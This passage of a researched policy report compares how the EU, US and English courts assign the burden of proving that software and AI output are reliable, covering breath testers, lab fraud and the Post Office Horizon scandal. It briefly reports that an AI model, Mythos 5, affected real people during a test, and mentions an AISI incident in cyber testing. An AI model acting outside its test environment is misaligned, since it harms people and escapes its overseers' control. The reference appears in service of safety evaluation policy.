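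Who does the counting also matters. AISI's pre-release tests provide some outside evidence, but much of what Apollo's claims cover happens inside the developer, during training and internal use. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company and test its safety claims there. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Such evaluators would see far more than a reviewer who receives only a finished document. They would meet IEEE's definition of independence only if the developer could neither restrict what they report nor cut their funding after bad news. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it offers this kind of evaluation, but the gap in outside access is still real.

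### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union legally requires some evidence of this kind. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing explains. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products or if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A general-purpose model is therefore not automatically high-risk, but a recruitment tool built on one can be.

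Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name:

| Duty | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life |
| Documentation | Describe before release how the system meets the requirements, and keep the file for ten years |
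| Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically, and keep the logs under the provider's control |
| Conformity assessment | Assess the system against the requirements before release, then sign a declaration and add the CE mark |
| Monitoring after release | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs |

The provider must also demonstrate that the system complies if a national authority makes a reasoned request, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*. The authority does not first have to prove that the system is dangerous. But under the Act as adopted in 2024, most providers of Annex III systems can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The Act therefore puts the burden of proof on these providers without requiring the independence that IEEE 1012 requires for its highest level.

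If a provider follows the EU's official "harmonised" standards, its system is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

Partly for this reason, the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in July, also cites slow preparations by national governments and a heavier-than-expected burden on companies. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted the duties to start when it confirmed that the standards were ready, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Parliament and the member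 states insisted on fixed dates. If the standards are late again, companies will have to show compliance without them.

### Whether developers should have to show safety before release

Supporters of such a duty can point out that the developer knows how it trained the model, controls access to it, and can stop the release. Outsiders often get little or no time with the finished model. If they had to prove danger first, they would be in the position of the Thiokol engineers before *Challenger*, and weak evidence of danger would count in favour of release. The National Academies committee wanted developers of other critical software to carry this burden, and there seems little reason to treat less predictable software more leniently.

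Critics worry about what the duty would demand in practice. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments only postpone the problem. A more basic objection is that requiring developers to guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended would amount to a ban, since, according to Taylor and colleagues, they cannot yet do so. People would then lose whatever good the models could have done. A heavy duty would also favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and the Nimrod's safety case shows that paperwork can be worthless.

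The engineers' standard requires only evidence that the risk is acceptable for a stated use, not a guarantee. A developer with weak evidence can therefore make a narrower claim. It could release a model only to certain users, withhold internet access, or require a person to approve each consequential action. After its own incident, AISI similarly stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Under this standard, a tool that drafts letters for a clerk to check would need much less evidence than an agent that runs a power station.

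This answer helps developers less if they want to publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training. Once anyone can download and modify the model, the developer can't limit its use, so the evidence has to cover far more situations, and some open models might never qualify. Critics could fairly call that a major drawback. A duty that starts at release can also come too late, because Mythos 5 affected real people during a test, and companies use their models internally before they sell them. Developers should therefore have to provide some of the evidence of safety before they first let a model act outside a sealed environment.

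## Who must prove what in United States courts

In an American federal court, the side that offers a machine's result as evidence, called the proponent, must satisfy several rules before the jury can hear it. In criminal cases the proponent is usually the prosecution, but a defendant who offers a machine's result must meet the same conditions. State courts have their own rules, which often resemble the federal ones.

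### Getting a machine's result admitted

| Rule | What the proponent must show | How convincingly | What usually satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | The result comes from a process that produces accurate results | Well enough that a reasonable jury could agree | A witness who knows the machine |
| 902(13) | The same, without a live witness | The same | A qualified person's signed certificate, with notice to the other side |
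| 902(14) | A copy of some data matches the original | The same | A certificate that the hashes match |
| 702 | An expert's method is reliable, and the expert applied it reliably | More likely than not | Validation studies, known error rates and the expert's own testimony |

A prosecutor who offers a printout from an instrument that identified a powder as cocaine must authenticate the printout under Rule 901, which means producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the prosecutor claims. A chemist might testify that she put the powder in the instrument, explain how the instrument works, and add that it passed its routine check that morning. Her testimony is enough if a reasonable jury could believe it, even if the judge does not.

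Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a qualified person sign a certificate instead of testifying in court. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. A certificate about hashes shows only that two files are identical, so an exact copy of one of Yvonne Woods's edited spreadsheets would match the edited file.

Authentication does not establish that a result is reliable. If an expert presents the result, Rule 702 requires the proponent to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Judges often consider the factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant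 scientists accept it.

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether the proponent has met these conditions, and may consider material that the jury could not hear. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that the standard for such decisions is "more likely than not". Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts nevertheless left the conditions in Rule 702 for the jury to weigh. A 2023 amendment therefore wrote the standard into that rule. A further amendment would write the same standard into Rule 104(a), and the judiciary has approved it for public comment from August 2026 (U.S. Courts, 2026).

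The proponent has to meet a higher standard for the soundness of the software than for the claim that nobody altered a particular data file. A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that a method is reliable has to exclude the expert's testimony, but if she thinks there is a 40% chance that a data file is genuine, she can still admit it, provided a reasonable jury could find it genuine. A defendant with real evidence of an alteration can also object under Rule 702 that the expert lacked sufficient data, but the defendant has to find that evidence first.

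The prosecution must still prove each element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, but it need not prove each piece of evidence to that standard. Jurors who doubt the laboratory's result can therefore convict if the other evidence is strong enough.

### Tampering and the chain of custody

Courts mostly treat possible tampering as a question about the chain of custody. The prosecution calls witnesses who say where an item was and who held it, and the judge asks whether the item is probably in much the same condition as when the police seized it. Items that could be swapped unnoticed, such as white powder, need a more complete account of their custody than a gun with a serial number.

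In *Gallego v. United States*, a leading case from 1960, a defendant in a marijuana case objected to gaps in the government's account of who had held the evidence. The federal appeals court held that, with no sign of tampering, the trial judge was "entitled to assume that this official would not tamper" with the containers. Lawyers call this the presumption of regularity. Courts assume that public officials have done their jobs properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

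Courts have applied similar reasoning to computers. In *United States v. Bonallo* (1988), a case about fraudulent withdrawals from cash machines, an appeals court held that the mere possibility of altering computer data did not make the bank's records untrustworthy. A defendant therefore needs something specific, such as a broken seal, a changed weight, a forged signature in the log, or a data file that differs from the instrument's own copy. Even then, the judge will often admit the challenged evidence and let the defence lawyer point out the problem to the jury. The Supreme Court endorsed this practice in 2009, quoting an earlier ruling that gaps in the chain of custody "normally go to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility".

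The presumption is a reasonable starting point if tampering is rare. If officials have altered one result in 1,000, a court that always presumes regularity will be right about the other 999. But it will also accept the altered result unless the defendant can discover the alteration. For most of the period from 2008 to 2023, a defendant in one of Woods's cases could have done so only by comparing her spreadsheet with files on the laboratory's instruments, and the laboratory was deleting those files. The defendant's failure to produce evidence of tampering would therefore have been almost no evidence that the result was genuine.

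### When the analyst has to testify

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors had used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a powder was cocaine, without calling the analysts. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the certificates were testimony, because the analysts had made them for use at a trial. Massachusetts argued that the defendant could have summoned the analysts himself. The majority replied that the prosecution has to bring its own witnesses to court, although a state may require the defendant to ask for them in advance.

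Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that confrontation would help "weed out not only the fraudulent analyst, but the incompetent one as well". This was optimistic, because Annie Dookhan, who worked at the laboratory that issued the certificates, later testified at trials without any defence lawyer exposing her fraud. Cross-examination works best when the lawyer already has a reason for suspicion. The ruling also does not require everyone who handled the sample to testify. The prosecution chooses which links in the chain of custody to prove through live witnesses, and risks the jury noticing the gaps.

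In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Court held that prosecutors could not introduce one analyst's certified report through a colleague who had not done or watched the test. Laboratories then often sent an expert to give an independent opinion based on the absent analyst's notes. *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) restricted that practice, holding that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, the statements help the jury only if they are true. The defendant's right to confront the analyst therefore applies if the statements count as testimony.

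Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such a report without repeating it to the jury, though Furman reports that most seem to have decided that the expert may not. That position conflicts with Rule 703, which lets experts rely on material the jury cannot hear if others in their field would reasonably rely on it. The committee left the rule unchanged in May 2026 because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the question.

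A defendant's right to confront witnesses does not extend to machines. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the raw data from a blood-testing instrument were not the statements of a person, and several other courts have agreed. A defendant can cross-examine the person who interprets a program's output but in most cases has no similar right to question the people who wrote the program. Access to the source code therefore depends on the rules about what each side must disclose to the other, and courts apply those rules differently, as they did for DNA software in *Anderson* and *Pickett*.

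### Breath-testing machines

Drivers have challenged breath tests more persistently than almost any other machine evidence, partly because the result alone can be enough to convict them. In New Jersey, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more is guilty whether or not they drove badly.

In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the Alcotest 7110, a machine made by the German company Dräger. The court had a retired judge hear evidence about it, and the defendants and the manufacturer each had a software firm examine the source code. The defendants' firm criticised the code for not following software industry standards, but the court did not think this made the results unreliable. Lemieux later decided something close to this about STRmix.

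But the examination did find a fault that could affect a case. When a driver gave a third breath sample, a buffer overflow (the program put more data into a part of its memory than that part could hold) could make the machine report a wrong result. The court ordered a correction to the software and set out how to recalculate results from tests with three samples. It also found problems that had nothing to do with coding errors:

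- The machine accepted breath samples that differed too much from each other, so the court tightened the limit.
- Many women over 60 could not blow the required 1.5 litres, so the court lowered the minimum for them to 1.2 litres. Otherwise, the state might have charged them with refusing the test.
- One of the machine's sensors became less accurate with age, so the court required calibration every six months instead of once a year.

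The court held that, with these changes, the machine was reliable enough for its results to be admissible. It also required prosecutors to produce the main calibration documents in each case. *Chun* is good evidence that a court can order a useful examination of source code without making the machine unusable, although the case took years and the fault affected only a minority of tests.

The larger failure came later, when Marc Dennis, a state police sergeant, skipped a calibration step that used an independent thermometer to check the temperature of the test solution. Technicians set the machine using vapour from this solution, which gives off more alcohol when it is warmer. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the state had to show by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt", that the machines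 were reliable without this step. The state failed to do so, and the ruling made more than 20,000 results inadmissible without any defendant having to prove that his own result was wrong.

In 2017, Massachusetts judge Robert Brennan decided a similar challenge, brought jointly by many defendants, to a newer Dräger machine, the Alcotest 9510. The state's highest court had ruled in *Commonwealth v. Camblin* (2015) that a judge should have held a hearing on the reliability of the older model, including its source code. Brennan found that the 9510 and its software were sound. But he ruled that prosecutors had not shown that calibrations before September 2014 were reliable, because the state office that calibrated the machines had no written procedure until then.

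Later that year, it emerged that the office had withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations from the defence lawyers in that litigation. The state dismissed the head of the office. Brennan extended the exclusion and required the office to make reforms, including applying for accreditation, before prosecutors could routinely use its results again. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court excluded tests from June 2011 to April 2019 and gave about 27,000 people a way to challenge their convictions. They still had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about the misconduct.

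In New Jersey, examining the code led to a modest correction, and in Massachusetts the judge found the software sound. In both states, courts excluded tens of thousands of results because of failures by the people who calibrated the machines. Validation studies of the machines could not have revealed those failures. The records withheld in Massachusetts could have, so the duty to disclose them mattered more there than the dispute over the code.

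### How proven misconduct moves the burden

Until 2012, a defendant who thought Dookhan had tampered with his sample would have needed specific evidence, like any other defendant. Her confession did not provide that evidence, because she could not say which samples she had tested properly. Most of these defendants had also pleaded guilty. To withdraw their pleas, they normally had to prove that serious government misconduct had occurred in their own case and had affected their decision to plead guilty.

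In *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that a defendant did not have to prove misconduct in his case if Dookhan had signed the certificate for the sample. Courts would presume egregious misconduct, and prosecutors could not rebut the presumption. The court reasoned that the government was responsible for the laboratory and that defendants should not suffer because nobody could reconstruct what she had done. A defendant still had to show a reasonable probability that he would have gone to trial if he had known of the misconduct. For example, a man caught with a large amount of drugs who accepted a short sentence might have pleaded guilty anyway.

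That made each case easier to win, but more than 20,000 convictions remained, and many defendants had no lawyer and did not know that Dookhan had tested their samples. In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), the defendants asked the court to dismiss every case at once. The court refused, but gave prosecutors 90 days to drop every case that they would not or could not prosecute again. To keep a case, they had to certify that they had enough evidence for a conviction without relying on Dookhan's work. They dropped 21,587 cases and kept a few hundred.

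After *Bridgeman*, prosecutors had to act to preserve a conviction, whereas previously the defendant had to act to overturn it. This change probably mattered more than the legal standard. The number of dismissals suggests that prosecutors thought few of these convictions were worth defending once they had to produce other evidence. It does not show how many results were false, because prosecutors also dropped cases that were old, minor or too expensive to retry.

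### Proposed Rule 707

The reliability requirements in Federal Rule of Evidence 702 apply to a witness who testifies as an expert. If a police officer only runs a search on a facial recognition system and reports the result, it is unclear whether anyone has to show that the system is reliable. A certificate under Rule 902(13) might allow the result into evidence without any witness.

The evidence committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department against. The published text covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, and is reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. If Rule 702 would have applied to a human witness who reached the same conclusion, the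 machine's conclusion had to meet that rule's four requirements to be admitted. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony, and parties should not be able to avoid the safeguards by leaving out the expert, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that this was already happening, especially in criminal cases.

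The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 was enough and that the new rule dealt with speculative future needs. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called the new rule redundant. One witness, whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published, searched the case law and found no example of anyone offering a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The search may have missed examples, because most criminal cases end in guilty pleas and judges rarely write opinions about results they admit without a dispute. It also covered only generative AI, while the committee was worried about older tools such as facial recognition too.

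The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) raised a different objection. It supported the rule's aims but argued that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, because a rule on how to admit machine evidence without an expert might look like an invitation to do so. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered this kind of criticism by pointing out that "the status quo already allows this". Her reply is convincing on the law, but a rule could still make the practice more common by alerting lawyers to it.

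On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the draft but did not release the new version for public comment, because it wanted technology experts to examine it first. In the version that Furman presents, the rule covers only artificial intelligence. The proponent must give the other side reasonable notice and must normally have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

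The explanatory note to the revised draft comes closer to the engineers' standard than anything in the current rules. Under it, judges would consider whether testers validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether people independent of the developer evaluated it, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. But a proponent could fall short on one of these and still succeed. The draft rule would also have made no difference in *Anderson*, where Mark Perlin testified as an expert and Rule 702 already applied.

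Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years, even if the committee resumes work. The committee arranged a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged it to discuss whether the opposing party can properly test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. After the autumn debate, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on lawyers, the pace of the technology and the difficulty of defining AI.

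### The draft rule on deepfakes

The committee has also been working on Rule 901(c), for cases where one side says the other's evidence is a deepfake, a convincing fake made with AI. Under the current rules, a witness can usually authenticate a recording by saying "that is a recording of our conversation."

Under the draft, a party that challenges an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone used generative AI to fabricate all or part of it. Just calling it a fake would not be enough. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises a recording would not ordinarily be enough at that point, because a good fake can fool someone who was there.

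The committee has held the draft back because judges have seen few such disputes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a survey answered by 931 federal judges, 45% of those asked. Fifteen had dealt with a claim that a photograph, video or audio recording was a deepfake. Deepfakes that nobody noticed would not appear in this count. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant had given the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. Nobody has established whether AI produced them, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed them.

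At the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI-generated images. If she is right, challengers will have to rely mainly on a file's history. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody that would have allowed tampering.

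A laboratory alteration can leave all three of these traces. But the draft applies only to fabrication by generative AI, so it would not help a defendant who showed that an analyst had typed a false value into a spreadsheet. The prosecution would have to prove that a suspicious video was more likely than not genuine, but it could still rely on the lower standard for the spreadsheet. The committee has asked whether the rule should cover all AI, not just generative AI. Even the broader version would not cover a false value typed by an analyst.

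## The presumption in England and Wales that computers work correctly

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a machine produces accurate results, whereas a US prosecutor who offers a machine's result must provide at least some evidence that it does. The presumption dates only from 2000, and the previous rule required nearly the opposite.

### Section 69 and its repeal

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes the older rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Anyone who wanted to use a statement in a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or that any malfunction could not have affected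 the document or its contents.

This requirement was easier to satisfy than it looks, because a certificate from someone responsible for running the computer was usually enough. In 1992 the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld a shoplifting conviction in which a store detective had vouched for the tills. In a 1997 case about a breath-testing machine with a wrong clock, Lord Hoffmann wrote that "one needs no expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working properly. That may be true of a till, since customers complain when it adds up wrongly.

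The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It argued that computers were becoming too complex for anyone to certify. It also pointed out that the party relying on a document often had no control over the computer that produced it. A defendant who wanted to use a bank's records to support an alibi had to meet the section's requirements too. The section also applied inconsistently, because an expert could base an opinion on a printout that the court could not admit by itself.

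These are good objections, but the Commission's other reason was weaker. It relied on the view of Colin Tapper, a law professor, that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from data entered incorrectly. It therefore assumed that users would nearly always notice a fault in the software itself. The Therac-25 had already shown that users might not notice a fault even when it was injuring people.

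Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from April 2000. The Commission expected courts to fall back on an old common-law presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly at the relevant time, which courts had applied to speedometers and traffic lights. Thousands of people see a traffic light every day and would report a fault, but only one shopkeeper may see a wrong figure in a branch's accounts.

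### What a defendant has to do

The presumption puts a burden of production on the defendant, who has to produce some evidence that the computer may have gone wrong. If she does, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working correctly. The Law Commission expected the prosecution to have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt.

In principle, this is generous to defendants. Suppose a shopkeeper's accounts show £20,000 more than she has in the safe, and the prosecution charges her with theft. She replies that she took nothing, so the computer must be wrong. Courts have generally wanted more specific evidence than that, such as a record of a similar fault at another branch or the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. But the prosecutor or its supplier holds those records and controls access to the system.

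The prosecution has a legal duty to disclose material that might reasonably help the defence. But the prosecution initially decides which material qualifies, and a defendant who asks for more has to explain why she thinks it exists. Without the error log, she may not know which error to ask about. Many defendants plead guilty and so never ask.

The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers blamed Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. They had their own expert and asked for more of the system's data, with little success. She was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010. Computer Weekly quotes her as later saying that the Post Office was protecting the reputation of a system "whose reliability I had questioned in my defence".

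Other things besides the presumption worked against her. The prosecution called an engineer from Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, so the jury heard evidence that the system worked. The jury did not know what Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about its faults.

### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, generally had to make up any shortfall it showed. The Post Office could also investigate and prosecute them itself, although it was the supposed victim. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, and the Post Office had prosecuted about 700 of them. *Computer says ‘guilty’* (Green, 2021) quotes a speech in which the barrister Paul Marshall said that the shortfall on the computer was the only evidence in almost all the cases.

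About 550 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the first version of the Horizon software, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was slightly better but still had a significant number of faults. Faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls in branch accounts on numerous occasions.

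In October 2015, for example, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded an £8,000 cash transfer to a smaller branch. The screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left a false difference of £24,000. Fujitsu then looked for similar cases and found 112 over five years. The fault was not immediately detectable, and it was not caused by someone typing in a wrong amount.

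Fraser also had to decide whether Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. In 2015 the Post Office had told the BBC that nobody could edit the transactions branches had recorded. But Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team, testified that staff changed branch data without telling the subpostmaster. Fujitsu's witnesses at first disputed this but later conceded the main point. Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. An alteration could look as if the subpostmaster had made it.

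The companies' own documents disproved the Post Office's claims. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office's lawyers had called a "red herring", and a separate record of each incident. In one entry from 2007, a Fujitsu employee who had corrected a branch's figures wrote that it was "best that the branch is not advised".

In 2010, the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a fault that made a discrepancy disappear from the branch's screen but not from the Post Office's central accounts. One proposed remedy was for Fujitsu to write a new figure into the branch's accounts. According to notes from the meeting, the participants acknowledged the moral implications of "changing branch data without informing the branch". They also worried that publicity might affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures. A Post Office lawyer received a Fujitsu report on the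 fault just before Misra's trial, but Misra's defence did not.

In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. Fraser, who did not have that advice, described the Post Office's attitude in 2013 as "dreadful complacency". A 2023 letter to the minister Kevin Hollinrake, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), argues that this was too kind. According to the letter, the Post Office had examined the problems closely and changed its strategy in late 2013 or early 2014 because of what it knew. Clarke's advice supports the claim that the Post Office knew of problems, but it is harder to prove from the advice why the strategy changed.

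The Criminal Cases Review Commission (2023), which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, had referred 51 of the convictions by January 2021, on the ground that the prosecutions were an abuse of process. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the defendants could not have had fair trials and that the prosecutions were an affront to justice. The Post Office had treated the Horizon data as necessarily correct, when "there could be no confidence as to that foundation". The judges added that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by leaving defendants to show that no money was missing.

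In 2024, Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions by statute. Police are still investigating possible crimes behind the prosecutions, and headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* reported 15 suspects at the end of November 2026.

### Capture, and a conviction under the old rule

Before Horizon, many smaller post offices did their accounts with a program called Capture. It ran on separate computers, so nobody could alter its figures over a network. *Major milestone in Post Office scandal* (Robinson, 2025) reports that 2,500 branches used it between 1992 and 1999.

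The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Owen, Patricia* describes the first Capture conviction to go back to the Court of Appeal. Patricia Owen managed a post office near Canterbury. She denied the Post Office's allegation that she had manipulated Capture's accounts to inflate payment claims. A jury convicted her of five counts of theft in June 1998, and she received a suspended prison sentence. The Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal, and she died in 2003.

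The old rule, section 69, was still in force at her trial and did not prevent her conviction. One case cannot show how well the rule worked in general, but this one gives reason to doubt that bringing it back would solve the problem.

The commission referred the case in October 2025, again on grounds of abuse of process. By then Sky News had found a previously unseen expert report that raised serious concerns about Capture. The Post Office was due to respond by 5 December but asked for an extension to 30 January, according to Coast FM's *Appeal court delay for first Capture case as Post Office requests extension*. It then opposed the appeal, although the government had agreed to compensate people affected by Capture. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that in June an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case"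 that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

The court was less patient in a later case, refusing the Post Office's request for two more months to respond to the appeal of Steve Marston, another former subpostmaster (Robinson, 2026, *Court of Appeal rejects Post Office bid to delay Capture scandal case*).

### What the engineers objected to

In 2020, Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas, all specialists in computing or software reliability, argued that neither the presumption nor section 69 matches how software behaves. Both rules treat a computer like a speedometer, as either working or not working. But nearly all large programs contain faults, and a program may process millions of transactions correctly and then get one wrong because of an unusual sequence of keystrokes. No one could honestly certify, or should presume, that such a program is free of faults.

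Even a very reliable program can be a poor basis for a prosecution, because prosecutors pick out the cases where the figures look wrong. Suppose the Post Office was right that Horizon was accurate 99.99% of the time, and software faults created a false shortfall in only one set of accounts in 10,000. If 14,000 branches each produced one set a month, there would be about 17 false shortfalls a year. The Post Office brought roughly 44 Horizon prosecutions a year. If half of the false shortfalls led to a prosecution, about one defendant in five would have been accused over money that was never missing.

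In 2021, Marshall and a group that included these four engineers proposed a remedy: two-stage disclosure. At the first stage, the party relying on a computer's output would hand over documents that a well-run organisation should already have: its log of known errors, records of changes to the system, security arrangements and any audits. If these revealed no relevant problem, the court could normally admit the evidence. If they were missing or revealed a problem, that party would have to prove at the second stage that the particular output was nevertheless reliable.

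The proposal addresses the defendant's lack of access, since she would get the error log without having to know what was in it. In Misra's case, the first stage should have revealed the fault discussed at the 2010 meeting. But the proposal depends on honest disclosure, and the Post Office had already failed in its existing disclosure duties. A fixed list of documents would at least make an omission easier to notice. The proposal would also do little about faults that nobody had recorded.

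### The attempts at reform

The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on the presumption from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection. It wanted to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports on the contents of phones.

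Breath-testing machines and phone extraction software do not fit the exclusion well. A breath-testing machine calculates its result, and the New Jersey examination of the Alcotest found a software fault that could make that result wrong. Phone extraction software can have security vulnerabilities, as Signal reported about Cellebrite's. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project at Northumbria University, suggested three tiers instead: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Scrutiny would depend on how complex, transparent and well regulated each technology was, and the burden of proof would move to the prosecution and its experts. The project also warned that reform would need funding, including for training judges.

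In a later paper, *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*, Thimbleby (2025) also argued for regulating digital technology and its developers.

In February 2026, Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a republished record of the proceedings, includes the amendment's text. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported the amendment in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), citing deepfakes and AI as further reasons.

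The minister, Alison Levitt, agreed that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*, she thought such a broad change could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. The change would cover not only bank accounting software but also the text messages, emails, social media posts, medical records, vehicle licensing printouts and criminal records that courts see every day.

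Her concern is serious. If a million prosecutions a year involved some computer output, and only 2% of them led to half a day's argument about whether the computer worked, those arguments would take up 10,000 court days a year. Victims and defendants already wait a long time for trial. In most of those cases, nobody would really doubt the message or the record. Some guilty defendants would raise the point just to delay, and some prosecutions would collapse because a phone company could not supply a witness. Since section 69 applied to both sides, innocent defendants could also lose evidence that helped them.

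Bringing back section 69 would also have achieved less than its supporters hoped. Long after it was repealed, Fujitsu employees still used its wording in witness statements to certify that Horizon had been operating properly or that any malfunction had not affected the data. Such formal assurances take up court time and help defendants very little.

Levitt said she could see "a very different case" for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence. Other members complained that the government had had years to think about it. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and returned on 10 March with a narrower one. That version, also on Parallel Parliament, would have abolished the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

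This answers most of the concern about routine cases, because an undisputed text message would need no proof. The second condition is a problem, though. Beeban Kidron, who supported reform, asked in the same debate how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A defendant could end up in the same position as Misra if the court decided whether her challenge was reasonable before she had seen the error log.

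James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, passed on comparisons that Levitt had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He argued that criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt. That is evidence that a stricter rule can work, but the comparison does not show what the rules cost or how often they expose faults.

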